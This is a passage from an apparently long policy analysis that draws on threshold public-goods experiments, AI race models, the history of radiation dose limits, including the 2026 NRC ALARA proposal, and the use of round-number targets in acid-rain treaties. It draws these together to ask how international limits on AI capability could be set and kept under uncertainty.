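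This is good evidence that the switch exists, but it comes from only ten groups per version. The results for the known target and the widest range match figures that Barrett and Dannenberg published elsewhere, so those two rows are probably not a new test. The experiment varied only the width of the range, not the size of the loss, which should move the dividing line just as much. With a loss of €100 instead of €15, the formula puts the line at about 105 chips, and even the 100-to-200 range would fall on the safe side. The experiment therefore can't support a general rule that doubt must be within 10% of the danger level.

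Players were also less selfish than the theory assumes. *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared the game with a version that had no catastrophe. Groups contributed 49 chips on average with no catastrophe, 77 when the target was known only to lie between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was known to be 150. Purely self-interested players would be expected to contribute nothing in the first two cases. Warning people of a catastrophe at an uncertain threshold therefore increased their contributions, but not enough to prevent it.

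### Unknown odds and late warnings

Players in the chip game knew that every number in the range was equally likely, but nobody can say that about the level at which AI becomes dangerous. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when the odds themselves are unknown, using groups of six with €40 each, much as Milinski had. In one version, a student left the room and spread 50 balls over a grid however they liked, without knowing what the balls were for. The placement of the balls set the odds for each possible target between €0 and €240, so neither the players nor the experimenters knew them.

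All ten groups reached €120 when they knew it was the target. When players knew only the odds of each possible target, two groups out of ten paid in that much when the odds were even, and two did when the odds clustered around €120. When the odds were unknown, one group did in one version and none did in the other. The differences between known and unknown odds are small, but average payments were also lower and more erratic when the odds were unknown. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some later studies find that groups do worse with unknown odds, and others find no significant effect.

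The failures in this game are a little surprising, because the total that was best for the group was a Nash equilibrium even with an uncertain target. But many other totals were also equilibria with similar payoffs, and players were guided by each other's opening moves. With the student's hidden odds, the group that contributed the least (€26) had put in €6 in the first round, and the group that contributed the most (€118) had put in €14. Groups that shared the burden evenly from the start did better. If this carries over to governments, an early and visibly fair step may help more when nobody knows the odds.

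Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether cooperation recovers if scientists later narrow the range. They had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Some groups began knowing only that the target was between $0 and $240, then received a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 had no real effect, but one that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised total payments from about $101 to $124. They put the average chance of averting catastrophe at 90% with a known target, 42% with the wide range and no warning, and 61% with the more precise warning. The rise from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant with ten groups in each version.

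A warning can also raise the expected target. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a newer experiment with 750 online players. Halfway through, some groups learned that the target was probably 150 tokens, not 100. Even with the more precise version of this warning, only 36% of groups reached 150, compared with 28% of groups that had faced an uncertain target averaging 150 from the start. The difference was not significant.

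More importantly, knowing the target did not guarantee that groups would reach it. Every group reached a known target of 100 tokens, but only 64% reached a known target of 150, probably because players had much less to gain from reaching the higher one. Each of the five players had 40 tokens and would lose 90% of what remained if the group failed. Meeting the target of 100 left each player with 20 tokens, against 4 if nobody contributed, while meeting the target of 150 left each with only 10. An AI limit set far below what companies can already build would be like the higher target, because complying would require a large sacrifice that better science about the danger level would not reduce.

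### What students can show about governments

The players in most of these experiments were anonymous students with a few tens of euros at stake, equal money and equal potential losses. Governments answer to ministries, companies and voters, watch their rivals for years, and can punish them. Barrett and Dannenberg think a treaty needs punishments when doubt about the danger level is large. Their model for this is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which used trade restrictions to make countries comply.

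The use of student players is probably the smaller problem, because doubt about the higher target also cut the success rate from 64% to 28% among 750 online players aged 18 to 79, whose average age was about 40. A larger problem is that the experimenters set the costs. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that they can't say whether giving up half or three-quarters of an endowment resembles the cost of meeting a climate goal. For AI, nobody has measured *X*, *c* or *b*, so negotiators can't use the experiments to work out how much doubt an agreement could survive.

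The experiments are evidence against the idea that fear of a shared catastrophe is enough to keep states within a limit. In the chip game, the student players knew the odds, could announce their plans and all stood to lose the same amount, but they still failed to prevent the catastrophe once the range of possible danger levels was moderately wide. Governments may well act more like the selfish players assumed in the theory than the students did, in which case they would cooperate less than the experiments suggest. But governments can also punish each other, which the students could not do, and this could help them cooperate.

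### Doubts that do less harm

In Barrett and Dannenberg's 2012 experiment, players still cooperated when they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be, as the theory predicts. A risk-neutral player treats an even chance of losing €10 or €20 as a loss of €15, so *X* and the dividing line stay the same. This is encouraging for AI, because experts disagree widely about how much harm a dangerous system would do, and states need not settle that question before they can agree on a limit.

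The result depends on everyone sharing the same doubt, though, since all the players faced the same unknown loss. If one government believes a catastrophe would be ten times worse than the other does, the agreement has to be worth keeping for the government with the lower estimate, whose dividing line is roughly ten times narrower.

Some theorists argue that doubt can help states cooperate. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan coined the phrase "veil of uncertainty" for the idea that people will accept fair terms when they can't tell how a rule will affect them. Suppose one state will gain 10 from a limit and the other will lose 4, and each thinks it is equally likely to be either one. Each expects to gain 3 on average, so both sign. If they knew the outcome before signing, the losing state would refuse unless the other paid it at least 4. Kolstad, in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary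 Pollution Agreements*, measured the difficulty of an agreement by the size of such payments, and found in a simple model that uncertainty about costs and benefits made agreement easier. *The role of uncertainty and learning* accepts that this can happen in climate agreements but argues that the conditions for it are the exception.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. When the states are less certain about whether superintelligence can be built and who would build it, pausing is rational over a wider range of conditions, because neither can count on winning.

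None of this contradicts Barrett, because it concerns a different kind of uncertainty. States are more willing to sign when they don't know who will win, but more willing to cheat afterwards when they don't know where the danger begins. AI negotiators would face both kinds of uncertainty, but they are likely to become less uncertain about who will win as they approach a specific number. If a limit sits just above today's best models, each government can see which of its companies it would stop. Uncertainty about who will win is greater if states agree on the method for setting a limit before they know the result, or if the rule will last long enough for the leader to change. Short fixed-term treaties have the drawback of giving the lead less time to change.

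### When one system is enough

In Barrett's game, everyone's restraint adds up. Emissions work this way because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so one country's cuts can partly make up for another's increases. AI capability doesn't add up like that. Two models that each score 60 on a test of a dangerous skill are not equivalent to one that scores 120, and a single developer's system might cause a catastrophe however careful everyone else has been.

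Suppose the danger level on a 100-point test is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 90, and two states both have models at 70. A state that moves to 71 adds a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe. If the extra point is worth $50 billion to it, it will hold back only if it expects to lose more than $1 trillion in a catastrophe. Suppose doubt about whether tests elicit a model's full capability widens the range to between 60 and 90, again with every point equally likely. Moving from 60 to 61 then adds only a one-in-thirty chance, so a state at 60 will hold back only if it expects to lose more than $1.5 trillion. Better tests would narrow the range and make restraint easier to sustain, even if estimates of the harm stayed the same.

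A state that is behind, by contrast, gains little safety by holding back. If its rival is already at 80, moving from 70 to 71 adds some risk, because a second system is a second chance for an accident or a theft, but most of the danger is already there. The state behind therefore has a strong reason to catch up. Roussel and colleagues found conditions in which the leader pauses and the other state keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. A leader that crosses the line thus tends to prompt its rival to cross it too, and neither then has much reason to come back down alone.

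*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build human-level AI in which a state that waits does not lower the chance of catastrophe, because its rival goes ahead anyway. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the decision, and states do not hold back however much they fear it. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

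The weak point is "anyway". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the rival respond. They modelled two AI firms and suggested that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and each firm chooses how fast to develop. The risk depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety, not on the firms' combined capability. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β the rate at which they shrink as its rival advances, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let λ be the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh found three cases:

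- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms race, and they can't sustain keeping pace with safety research.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing is stable and so is pacing, in which both firms advance only as fast as safety does.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The danger rate of 0.9 puts the firms in the middle case, where both would prefer pacing but could get stuck racing. This is the same coordination problem as in Milinski's game, and it is where an agreement would help most. Faster safety research makes pacing stable under a wider range of conditions.

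Pacing works in the model because a leader that slows down near the safety line can expect its rival, which also has a lot to lose, to catch up and then slow down too. This model differs from the pessimistic one mainly in whether real governments would behave this way. The September talks and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing are too recent to settle the question.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms always know where the safety line is. They do examine doubt about the rival, with each firm seeing the other's models only after a fixed delay. Pacing fails below the lower cut-off and survives above the upper one, whatever the delay. In between, if the risk never climbs too high, pacing survives only when the delay is short, because a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can react. A treaty that covered only released models would leave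 such a delay in place.

An agreed limit might make up for some of what states don't know about the danger level. In Barrett's account, a known danger level deters cheating because all players can see the line and crossing it would harm them. States can also see an agreed limit, even if it is in the wrong place, and they can add a penalty by promising to resume racing if anyone crosses it. Barrett doubts such threats because, once someone has cheated, both sides would rather renegotiate than carry out a punishment that hurts them both. A milder threat, to catch up and then stop again, may be more believable, and it would leave the cheater with only a temporary lead. Either response depends on both governments agreeing that a breach has happened, which is hard when two competent laboratories can score the same model on different sides of the limit.

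## Radiation dose limits and the idea of acceptable risk

Regulators have limited people's exposure to radiation since the 1930s. At first they assumed that some dose carried no risk of cancer, but they never found one, and they later decided how much risk a worker could reasonably be asked to bear. Radiation dose is easier to measure than AI capability, because a badge records a worker's dose fairly well and two laboratories will usually agree on the reading, and most of the argument has been about where to set the limit.

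Early limits used the *roentgen*, a measure of how strongly X-rays ionise air. Modern limits use the *sievert* (Sv), which also accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. Americans still use the *rem*, which is a hundredth of a sievert. For X-rays over the whole body, one roentgen is roughly one rem, or 10 millisieverts (mSv). A chest X-ray gives about 0.1 mSv, and natural sources give most people 2 or 3 mSv a year.

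Radiation does two kinds of harm. Large doses kill enough cells to cause burns or cataracts, and these effects appear only above some threshold. A higher dose also makes cancer more likely, but no more severe. A dose limit can completely prevent harms like burns and cataracts, but it can only reduce the chance of cancer.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists that first met in 1928, recommends the radiation dose limits that most countries start from. Its recommended limit for workers has fallen about 25-fold.

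| Year | ICRP limit for workers | Roughly, per year | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 0.2 roentgen a day | 500 mSv | X-ray operators at this level seemed healthy |
| 1950 | 0.3 roentgen a week, measured in air | 150 mSv | More people exposed, and growing worry about delayed harm |
| Late 1950s | 5 rem a year, averaged from age 18 | 50 mSv | Hereditary damage and leukaemia |
| 1977 | 50 mSv in any one year | 50 mSv | Average risk similar to that in safe industries |
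| 1990 | 100 mSv over five years, at most 50 in one year | 20 mSv | A higher cancer estimate, set against the most risk workers would tolerate |
| 2007 | No change | 20 mSv | Similar cancer estimate |

### A dose without harm

The first radiation protection rules set no numerical dose limits. German radiologists issued guidelines in 1913 after colleagues had died, according to the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*. British guidelines in 1915 and 1921 set maximum working hours and required leisure time for X-ray operators. By 1931 specialists had adopted the idea of a *tolerance dose*, an amount the body could take every day without injury.

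The 1934 figure comes from the work of Arthur Mutscheller, a physicist who visited well-run X-ray departments in the 1920s and estimated the doses their staff received. The staff seemed well, and their monthly dose was about a hundredth of the dose that reddens skin. Reddening takes about 600 roentgens, so a hundredth is 6 roentgens, or 0.24 a day over 25 working days. The ICRP rounded this down to 0.2.

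The American advisory committee chose a limit of 0.1 roentgen a day, half the ICRP's 0.2, from much the same data, and the difference came mostly from rounding. The committee agreed on its figure in 1934, a few months before the ICRP chose 0.2, although the National Academies give the date as 1936, when the figure appeared in the committee's X-ray handbook. The Manhattan Project used the American figure for its workers during the war.

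A few dozen people who looked healthy were very weak evidence that a dose was safe. They could show that it did not quickly burn skin or damage blood, but they could not show anything about cancers that take twenty or thirty years to appear.

By 1950 the atomic industry was exposing far more people to radiation, often of a more penetrating kind. The ICRP cut its limit to 0.3 roentgen a week and urged employers to reduce exposure to the lowest possible level, which suggests it did not assume that doses below the limit were harmless.

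### Harm without a threshold

Hermann Muller showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments found no dose too small to cause them. In the early 1950s doctors following the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki began to see more leukaemia than expected. In 1956 expert panels in Britain and the United States warned of hereditary damage to whole populations. The ICRP responded by limiting workers to an average of 5 rem a year. A worker's total could not exceed 5 rem for each year worked past the age of 18, though someone with a low total could receive up to 12 rem in a single year.

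The vocabulary changed along with the number. In 1954 the American committee replaced "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose" and accepted the *linear no-threshold model*. This is the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero:

extra lifetime risk = risk coefficient × dose

If the coefficient is 5% per sievert, 100 mSv adds 0.5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer and 10 mSv adds 0.05. Under the model, doses also add up across people. Ten thousand people who receive 10 mSv each should suffer about five extra deaths, the same number as a thousand people who receive 100 mSv each.

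The best evidence for a straight-line relationship between radiation dose and cancer risk comes from the long study of the atomic bomb survivors, whose cancer deaths rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, extra deaths are hard to detect because about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. If the added risk is 5% per sievert, researchers would need to follow about 26,000 people to see the effect of 100 mSv, even if they knew exactly how many would have died without it. To see the effect of 10 mSv, they would need a hundred times as many people, about 2.6 million, so larger studies are unlikely to show soon whether the straight line continues at low doses.

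Biology doesn't settle the question either. Cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to low doses, which would make those doses less harmful than the linear model predicts. The ICRP makes some allowance for this by halving the slope observed at high doses. But a true threshold, below which radiation does no harm, would require perfect repair at low doses. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, judged that unlikely in 2012. Others hold that low doses are beneficial, an idea called *hormesis*. In 2015 petitioners asked the NRC to drop the linear model on that basis, double the worker limit and raise the public limit to match. The NRC refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation.

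The linear model is partly a policy choice. When the NRC adopted it for its current rules in 1991, the commissioners acknowledged that nobody had firmly established whether low doses cause cancer, or whether the effect is proportional to the dose. They chose the model because there was no convincing evidence for a threshold.

### A risk to accept

Once regulators accept that every dose carries some risk, they cannot simply call a limit safe and must say what risk it allows and why that risk is tolerable. The ICRP first tried this in 1977, when it published its first numerical estimate of cancer risk, 1% per sievert. Roger Clarke, who later chaired the commission, described the reasoning in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011).

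The ICRP compared radiation work with industries that had good safety records, where accidents killed no more than about 1 worker in 10,000 each year. Where employers applied the annual limit of 50 mSv, the average worker received about 5 mSv a year. Assuming a 1% risk of death per sievert, that dose carries a risk of 5 in 100,000, half the rate in the comparison industries. The ICRP therefore kept the 50 mSv limit and dropped the formula that had let workers exceed it in some years.

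This comparison gave the ICRP an argument for keeping a limit that was already twenty years old, but it relied on the average risk. A worker who received the full 50 mSv ran a yearly risk of 5 in 10,000, five times the benchmark. Clarke judges that the 1977 document did not justify the risk at the limit.

The ICRP put more weight on two other principles. Nobody should expose people to radiation without a net benefit, and employers should keep every dose "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), taking economic and social factors into account. Under the linear model, each unit of dose does the same expected harm, so a regulator can put a price on avoiding it. ALARA then means that employers should keep spending until the next reduction costs more than it is worth.

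### The 1990 cut

The estimated cancer risk from radiation rose sharply in the 1980s, partly because scientists recalculated the doses that atomic bomb survivors had received. Earlier estimates had assumed a large number of neutrons at Hiroshima, and neutrons do more damage than gamma rays for the same energy. The new calculations, made in 1986, removed most of the neutrons, so scientists attributed more of the cancers to gamma rays and raised their estimate of the risk from gamma rays.

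The longer record of tumours among the survivors was probably a larger cause than the recalculation. Clarke gives it as the principal reason in the Nuclear Energy Agency history. It changed how scientists projected future cancers. In 1977 they had assumed that a dose adds a fixed number of cancers whatever a person's natural risk, but the later record was a better fit for a percentage increase in the natural rate. That rate rises steeply with age, so survivors who had been young in 1945 could expect many more radiation cancers in their seventies than the old model implied.

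By 1990 the ICRP's estimate for workers was 4% per sievert, four times the 1977 figure. Over a working life from 18 to 65, or 47 years, the arithmetic is:

- **At 50 mSv a year**, the total dose is 2.35 Sv, and 2.35 × 4% gives a 9.4% chance of dying of a cancer caused by the work.
- **At 20 mSv a year**, the total is 0.94 Sv, and the chance is 3.8%.

The natural chance of dying of cancer is about 25%. A fuller calculation that accounts for people who die of other causes first gives slightly lower figures, especially at 50 mSv.

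To choose between the possible dose limits, the ICRP had to decide what level of risk was too high. It reasoned that a 1 in 100 chance of death each year was clearly unacceptable, while 1 in 1,000 was about the most that workers ordinarily accepted, provided that they knew about the risk, gained something from the job and had employers who had done what they reasonably could to reduce it. Over a 47-year working life, an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 adds up to 4.7%. With an allowance for non-fatal cancers and hereditary damage, the lifetime risk from 20 mSv a year is about 5%, close to that level, while the risk from 50 mSv a year is far above it.

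The fit depends on how one counts risk. If the risk must never exceed 1 in 1,000 in any single year, 20 mSv fails too, because a worker exposed at that rate exceeds that level in their early sixties. The ICRP had to decide whether a death at 78 matters as much as one at 50, a question that studies of survivors could not settle.

The final limit was also partly a compromise after a tied vote. The drafting group proposed a flat 20 mSv a year, and the twelve members of the main commission split six to six, in the only vote Clarke knew of there. The chairman, Dan Beninson, favoured 20 but would not use his casting vote. The members then agreed on 100 mSv over five years with no more than 50 in any one year, so employers who needed 50 in a busy year could still use it.

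The risk estimate had risen fourfold, but the ICRP cut the limit only by a factor of 2.5. The estimated risk of fatal cancer from a working lifetime at the limit therefore rose from 2.4% under the 1977 limit and science to 3.8% under those of 1990. Keeping the risk at 2.4% would have required a limit of about 12.5 mSv a year. The ICRP had stopped comparing the average worker with safe industries and had adopted an easier test, comparing the most exposed worker with the most dangerous job considered tolerable.

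Setting radiation dose limits by acceptable risk requires a coefficient that converts a dose into a chance of death. Nobody has a coefficient that converts an AI system's test score into a chance of catastrophe, which is the main difficulty with proposals to set AI thresholds by expected harm.

### The public, the eye and 2007

Members of the public get a lower limit, since they include children and gain little from the exposure. In 1977 the ICRP recommended 5 mSv a year, although its risk estimate implied a lifetime average of only 1 mSv a year. It argued that a 5 mSv limit for the most exposed group would in practice keep people to about that average. It lowered the limit to 1 mSv in 1985 and confirmed this in 1990. The ICRP found this limit harder to choose than the one for workers. People seemed to regard a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000 as trivial and to object as an imposed risk approached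 1 in 10,000, which left a wide range to choose from. The ICRP also looked at how much natural radiation varies from place to place. A lifetime at 1 mSv a year carries a fatal cancer risk of about 0.4%.

In 2007 the ICRP completed another review and left its dose limits unchanged. Its estimate of total harm to workers had fallen by about a quarter, from 5.6% to 4.2% per sievert, with half of the fall due to a much lower figure for hereditary damage. The commission could have used this to raise the worker limit to about 27 mSv, but it didn't. Limits in this field have generally been lowered when risk estimates rose and left alone when they fell.

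Specialists long believed that radiation caused cataracts only above a clear threshold dose, and the ICRP based its limit for workers' eyes on that threshold. The limit was 300 mSv a year in 1977 and 150 by 1990. Studies of bomb survivors, Chernobyl clean-up workers and doctors who use X-rays during heart procedures then found cataracts at much lower doses. In 2011 the ICRP put the threshold at about 500 mSv, roughly a tenth of its earlier figure, and cut the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year. Some researchers now suspect that cataracts have no threshold at all. The eye limit has fallen further than the limit based on accepted risk.

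The NRC has kept its annual limit of 150 mSv for the eye, partly because this is less than half the new threshold of 500 mSv. The comparison is misleading if damage accumulates, as the ICRP assumes, because a worker exposed at that limit would reach the threshold in a little over three years.

### Who adopts the numbers

The ICRP can only recommend dose limits, and each government decides whether and when to adopt them. The European Union put the 1990 limits into a directive in 1996, and Britain followed with regulations in 1999. The United States still allows workers 50 mSv a year.

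The United States kept its 50 mSv limit for workers mostly for procedural reasons. American regulators had spent the 1980s rewriting their rules around the ICRP's 1977 recommendations, and they finished in 1991, months after the ICRP had replaced them. They adopted the newer 1 mSv limit for the public, which dated from 1985, but not the new limit for workers. In April 2012 NRC staff asked to start work on a lower worker limit, and the commissioners refused. A wider attempt to update the rules drew about 3,000 form letters and 90 individual comments in 2014, most of them unfavourable, and the NRC dropped it in 2016. It argued that few workers came near 50 mSv anyway, so a lower limit would cost money and change little.

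For about three decades, two groups of rich countries with the same evidence and the same expert advice have had worker limits that differ by a factor of 2.5. This has caused little friction, because an American worker's dose does not harm anyone in France. Governments have much less reason to tolerate such a gap for AI if they believe that a system built in one country could cause a disaster in others. An expert commission could still draft the AI limit, but voluntary adoption, which has worked tolerably well for radiation, would not protect other states from one that declines.

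### The duty below the limit

Average doses have stayed far below the limit, about a tenth of it in the figures the ICRP used in 1977. Radiation employers mostly haven't used their full allowance, unlike the navies that signed the Washington treaty, which built up to their 10,000-ton cap. This is partly because of ALARA, and partly because nobody wants radiation for its own sake and high doses make work slow and expensive. AI developers do want capability, so a duty to keep it as low as reasonably achievable would require them to hold back their own products. A similar duty could more plausibly apply to the risk a system poses, which developers could reduce through safeguards and security.

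In the United States, ALARA is now in doubt. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, which he described in the order as lacking a "sound scientific basis", and to consider replacing them with fixed limits. The NRC published its response, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, on 15 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August (Holland & Knight, 2026).

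The NRC kept the linear model because it found no alternative ready for use in regulation. It also rejected a pass-or-fail limit for cancer, because scientists do not agree that a threshold exists. According to a 2020 analysis the agency cited, any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. The main annual limits stay at 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public.

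The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which duties begin at set doses. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) explains that employers must train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 0.5. Below the 5 rem limit, employers could decline further protection by showing that it costs too much, and the NRC gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable price. Suppose $50,000 of shielding would spare 20 workers 0.1 rem a year each for ten years. That saves 20 person-rem, worth $104,000, so the employer should buy it. If it spared them only 0.01 rem a year, the saving would be worth $10,400 and the employer could refuse. Assuming a 5% risk of death per sievert, the NRC's example price is about $10 million per death avoided.

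The proposal would also allow higher doses in some cases. Workers could exceed some annual limits if their total dose over several years stayed within a cap, and companies could apply case by case for higher limits on public exposure. The NRC would let people caring for patients receiving radioactive treatment voluntarily accept higher doses.

Supporters say that "reasonably" has dropped out of ALARA in practice. According to the NRC, companies often spend far more per unit of dose avoided than the agency's benchmark, because they fear an inspector will ask why they didn't do more. *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026) quotes Justin Friedman, a nuclear consultant and former State Department official, calling the rule a "moving target". Too much caution can also hurt people. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection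 and Measurements, gave the example of a worker in full protective gear and a respirator, who moves slowly and may suffer heat stress that does more harm than the small dose avoided would have.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, replied that ALARA already allows trade-offs and that the NRC should improve it. He also objected to raising the limit on radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living at a plant's boundary. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to clarify "reasonable" and keep the principle, though she told McDermott she could be persuaded.

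The immediate stakes seem modest. The NRC estimates that the change would save the whole industry about $9.5 million a year and the agency itself under $1 million, which is little for a country with more than 90 reactors. Companies could keep their existing protection programmes. The estimate leaves out what designers of new reactors would gain from clearer rules, and that gain is the main reason for the change.

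The critics' best argument is that the NRC declined to lower the 5 rem limit partly because doses were already well below it, and ALARA helped to keep them there. Higley made this point to McDermott and suggested that the United States may need to match the international limit if it drops ALARA. The agency replied that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, but that is hard to reconcile with the linear model it has just reaffirmed. A worker who received 5 rem (50 mSv) a year would reach 100 mSv, the level at which the survivor data show a clear effect, in two years.

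The NRC and its supporters expect doses to stay low without the duty, since high-radiation work will still be expensive. They may well be right about large existing plants, which have been in the habit of limiting doses for decades. New companies with small reactors have no such habit, and the proposal is meant mainly to help them.

On 18 September two senior Democrats on the congressional spending committees, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, wrote to the NRC asking for ten years of data on workers' doses and any analysis of how the multi-year averaging would affect workers' health (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). In October the NRC finalised a different rule, on test data from government demonstration reactors (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test*, 2026). It had not issued a final radiation rule by late October, so its licensees still had to follow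 ALARA. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA for its own reactors without asking for public comment.

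## Round numbers in emission and temperature agreements

The ICRP chose a limit of 50 millisieverts and later one of 20, although nothing in the cancer data pointed to a round number. Governments also tend to settle on round numbers when they negotiate with each other over pollution. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained why this happens and why such numbers can be hard to change.

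### Focal points

A *focal point* is an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. The American Economic Association recounts that Schelling asked his students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other. Many said noon, under the clock at Grand Central Station. Noon is no better for a meeting than 11:40, but each person can expect the other to think of it.

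Schelling also asked 40 people to divide $100 with a partner without talking. Each wrote down a claim and received it only if the two claims totaled $100 or less. Thirty-six people claimed exactly $50. In another game, two players with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax bill, and most chose to pay in proportion to their incomes, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most players chose an even split. Which division stands out depends on the information people have, so a negotiator can gain a lot by choosing the figures in the briefing papers.

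Schelling thought negotiators need focal points even when they can talk to each other. In most bargains, both sides would prefer any of a range of outcomes to no deal, and each knows that the other could concede a little more. A side that makes a concession therefore needs a stopping place that its opponent will recognise. Someone who demands 60% and retreats to 50% can hold there, but after a retreat to 49% the opponent will expect further concessions. The argument for such a position is often just "If not here, where?" Two governments that wanted AI limits of 60 and 75 on the same test could stop at the midpoint or at 70, but a government that proposed 68 would struggle to explain why it couldn't accept 69.

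A focal point does not have to be fair. During the Second World War, the countries that set up a relief agency for liberated areas considered many formulas for sharing the cost and settled on 1% of each country's national product, which was also what the United States wanted.

Schelling's games were small and informal, and almost any number looks like an obvious choice once people have agreed on it. A better test of his idea is whether governments keep returning to a round number when they have good reasons to choose another.

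### The same 30% for everyone

European and North American governments signed a convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979, under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Sulphur dioxide from burning coal and oil was falling as acid rain and killing fish in Scandinavian lakes, but the convention set no numerical targets for reducing these emissions. In 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed that every country cut its sulphur emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993.

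*Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) collects accounts from the people who negotiated the 30% figure. Dieter Jost, a West German delegate, remembered a "very simple calculation" that won over officials in Munich in one afternoon and evening in June 1984. Equipment that cleans a power station's flue gas removes 80% to 95% of the sulphur dioxide, and fitting it to every power station would cut most countries' total emissions by about 30%. The calculation justified a number the Nordic countries had proposed a year earlier. It was based on what the equipment could remove, not on how much acid a lake could take, and Jost himself calls the scientific basis poor.

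The simplicity of the 30% figure helped it to spread. Ten countries committed to it in Ottawa in March 1984, and 21 signed a protocol in Helsinki in July 1985, according to a list in Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament. Drafting took about half a year. The whole duty fits into one sentence of UNECE's *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1985).

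Some signatories also had to do little extra to meet the duty. The Soviet Union already planned to cut sulphur emissions in its European territory by at least 43%, mainly by switching power stations to gas. But it wanted to keep the location of its industry secret, and a map of its emissions would have revealed it. The protocol therefore let each country choose between cutting its national emissions and cutting the amount that blew across its borders, which the Soviet Union could report without the map. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish negotiator, suspects that Moscow also hoped to divide NATO, whose members were then quarrelling over new American missiles in Europe.

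Britain refused to sign an agreement on equal percentage cuts with a 1980 base year because it had already cut its emissions in the 1970s. A minister told the House of Lords that the government planned a further 30% cut from 1980 levels by the end of the 1990s, which would leave emissions 47% below their 1970 peak (Hansard, 1985). These figures imply that Britain had cut about 24% before 1980, none of which counted towards the target. The fairness of an equal percentage cut depends on its base year, and 1980 favoured countries that had not yet started cutting.

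Every party met the target, and together they cut emissions by more than half by 1993. How much of this the protocol caused is unclear, because several countries that never signed made similar cuts, and gas, nuclear power and the collapse of East European industry all reduced emissions.

The best evidence that 30% had become a focal point is that governments used it again for other pollutants, where the Munich calculation about power stations could not justify it. In 1988 some of them drafted a declaration promising a 30% cut in nitrogen oxides, which come largely from vehicles and pose a different engineering problem. Britain objected to an "arbitrary percentage target", according to Hansard (1988). In 1991 governments signed a protocol that set another 30% cut, for volatile organic compounds such as solvent and petrol vapours, according to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd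 and colleagues, 2019).

### Cuts that follow the damage

A uniform cut wastes money because a tonne of sulphur does little harm on chalky soil and a great deal on thin soil over granite. In 1988 the convention's governing body decided to base the next agreements on *critical loads*. The critical load of a lake or forest is the estimated amount of pollution below which, as far as anyone knows, it suffers no significant harm. Critical loads are mapped separately for each area of Europe.

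Countries mapped their own critical loads. A centre in Oslo calculated how much of each country's sulphur landed in every other country, in tables known as "blame matrices". Three computer models combined these data with each country's costs of cutting emissions and searched for the cheapest set of national cuts that would reach a given goal.

The models soon showed that no feasible set of cuts would bring sulphur below the critical load everywhere, so negotiators had to choose an interim goal. They first asked each government to name a target for its own territory, but some never did, and a strict target in one country would have imposed large costs on others. In 1992 they dropped that idea and tried alternatives, including protecting an equal share of ecosystems in every area. They finally took up a Norwegian suggestion to reduce the excess over the critical load by the same percentage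 everywhere, and settled on 60%.

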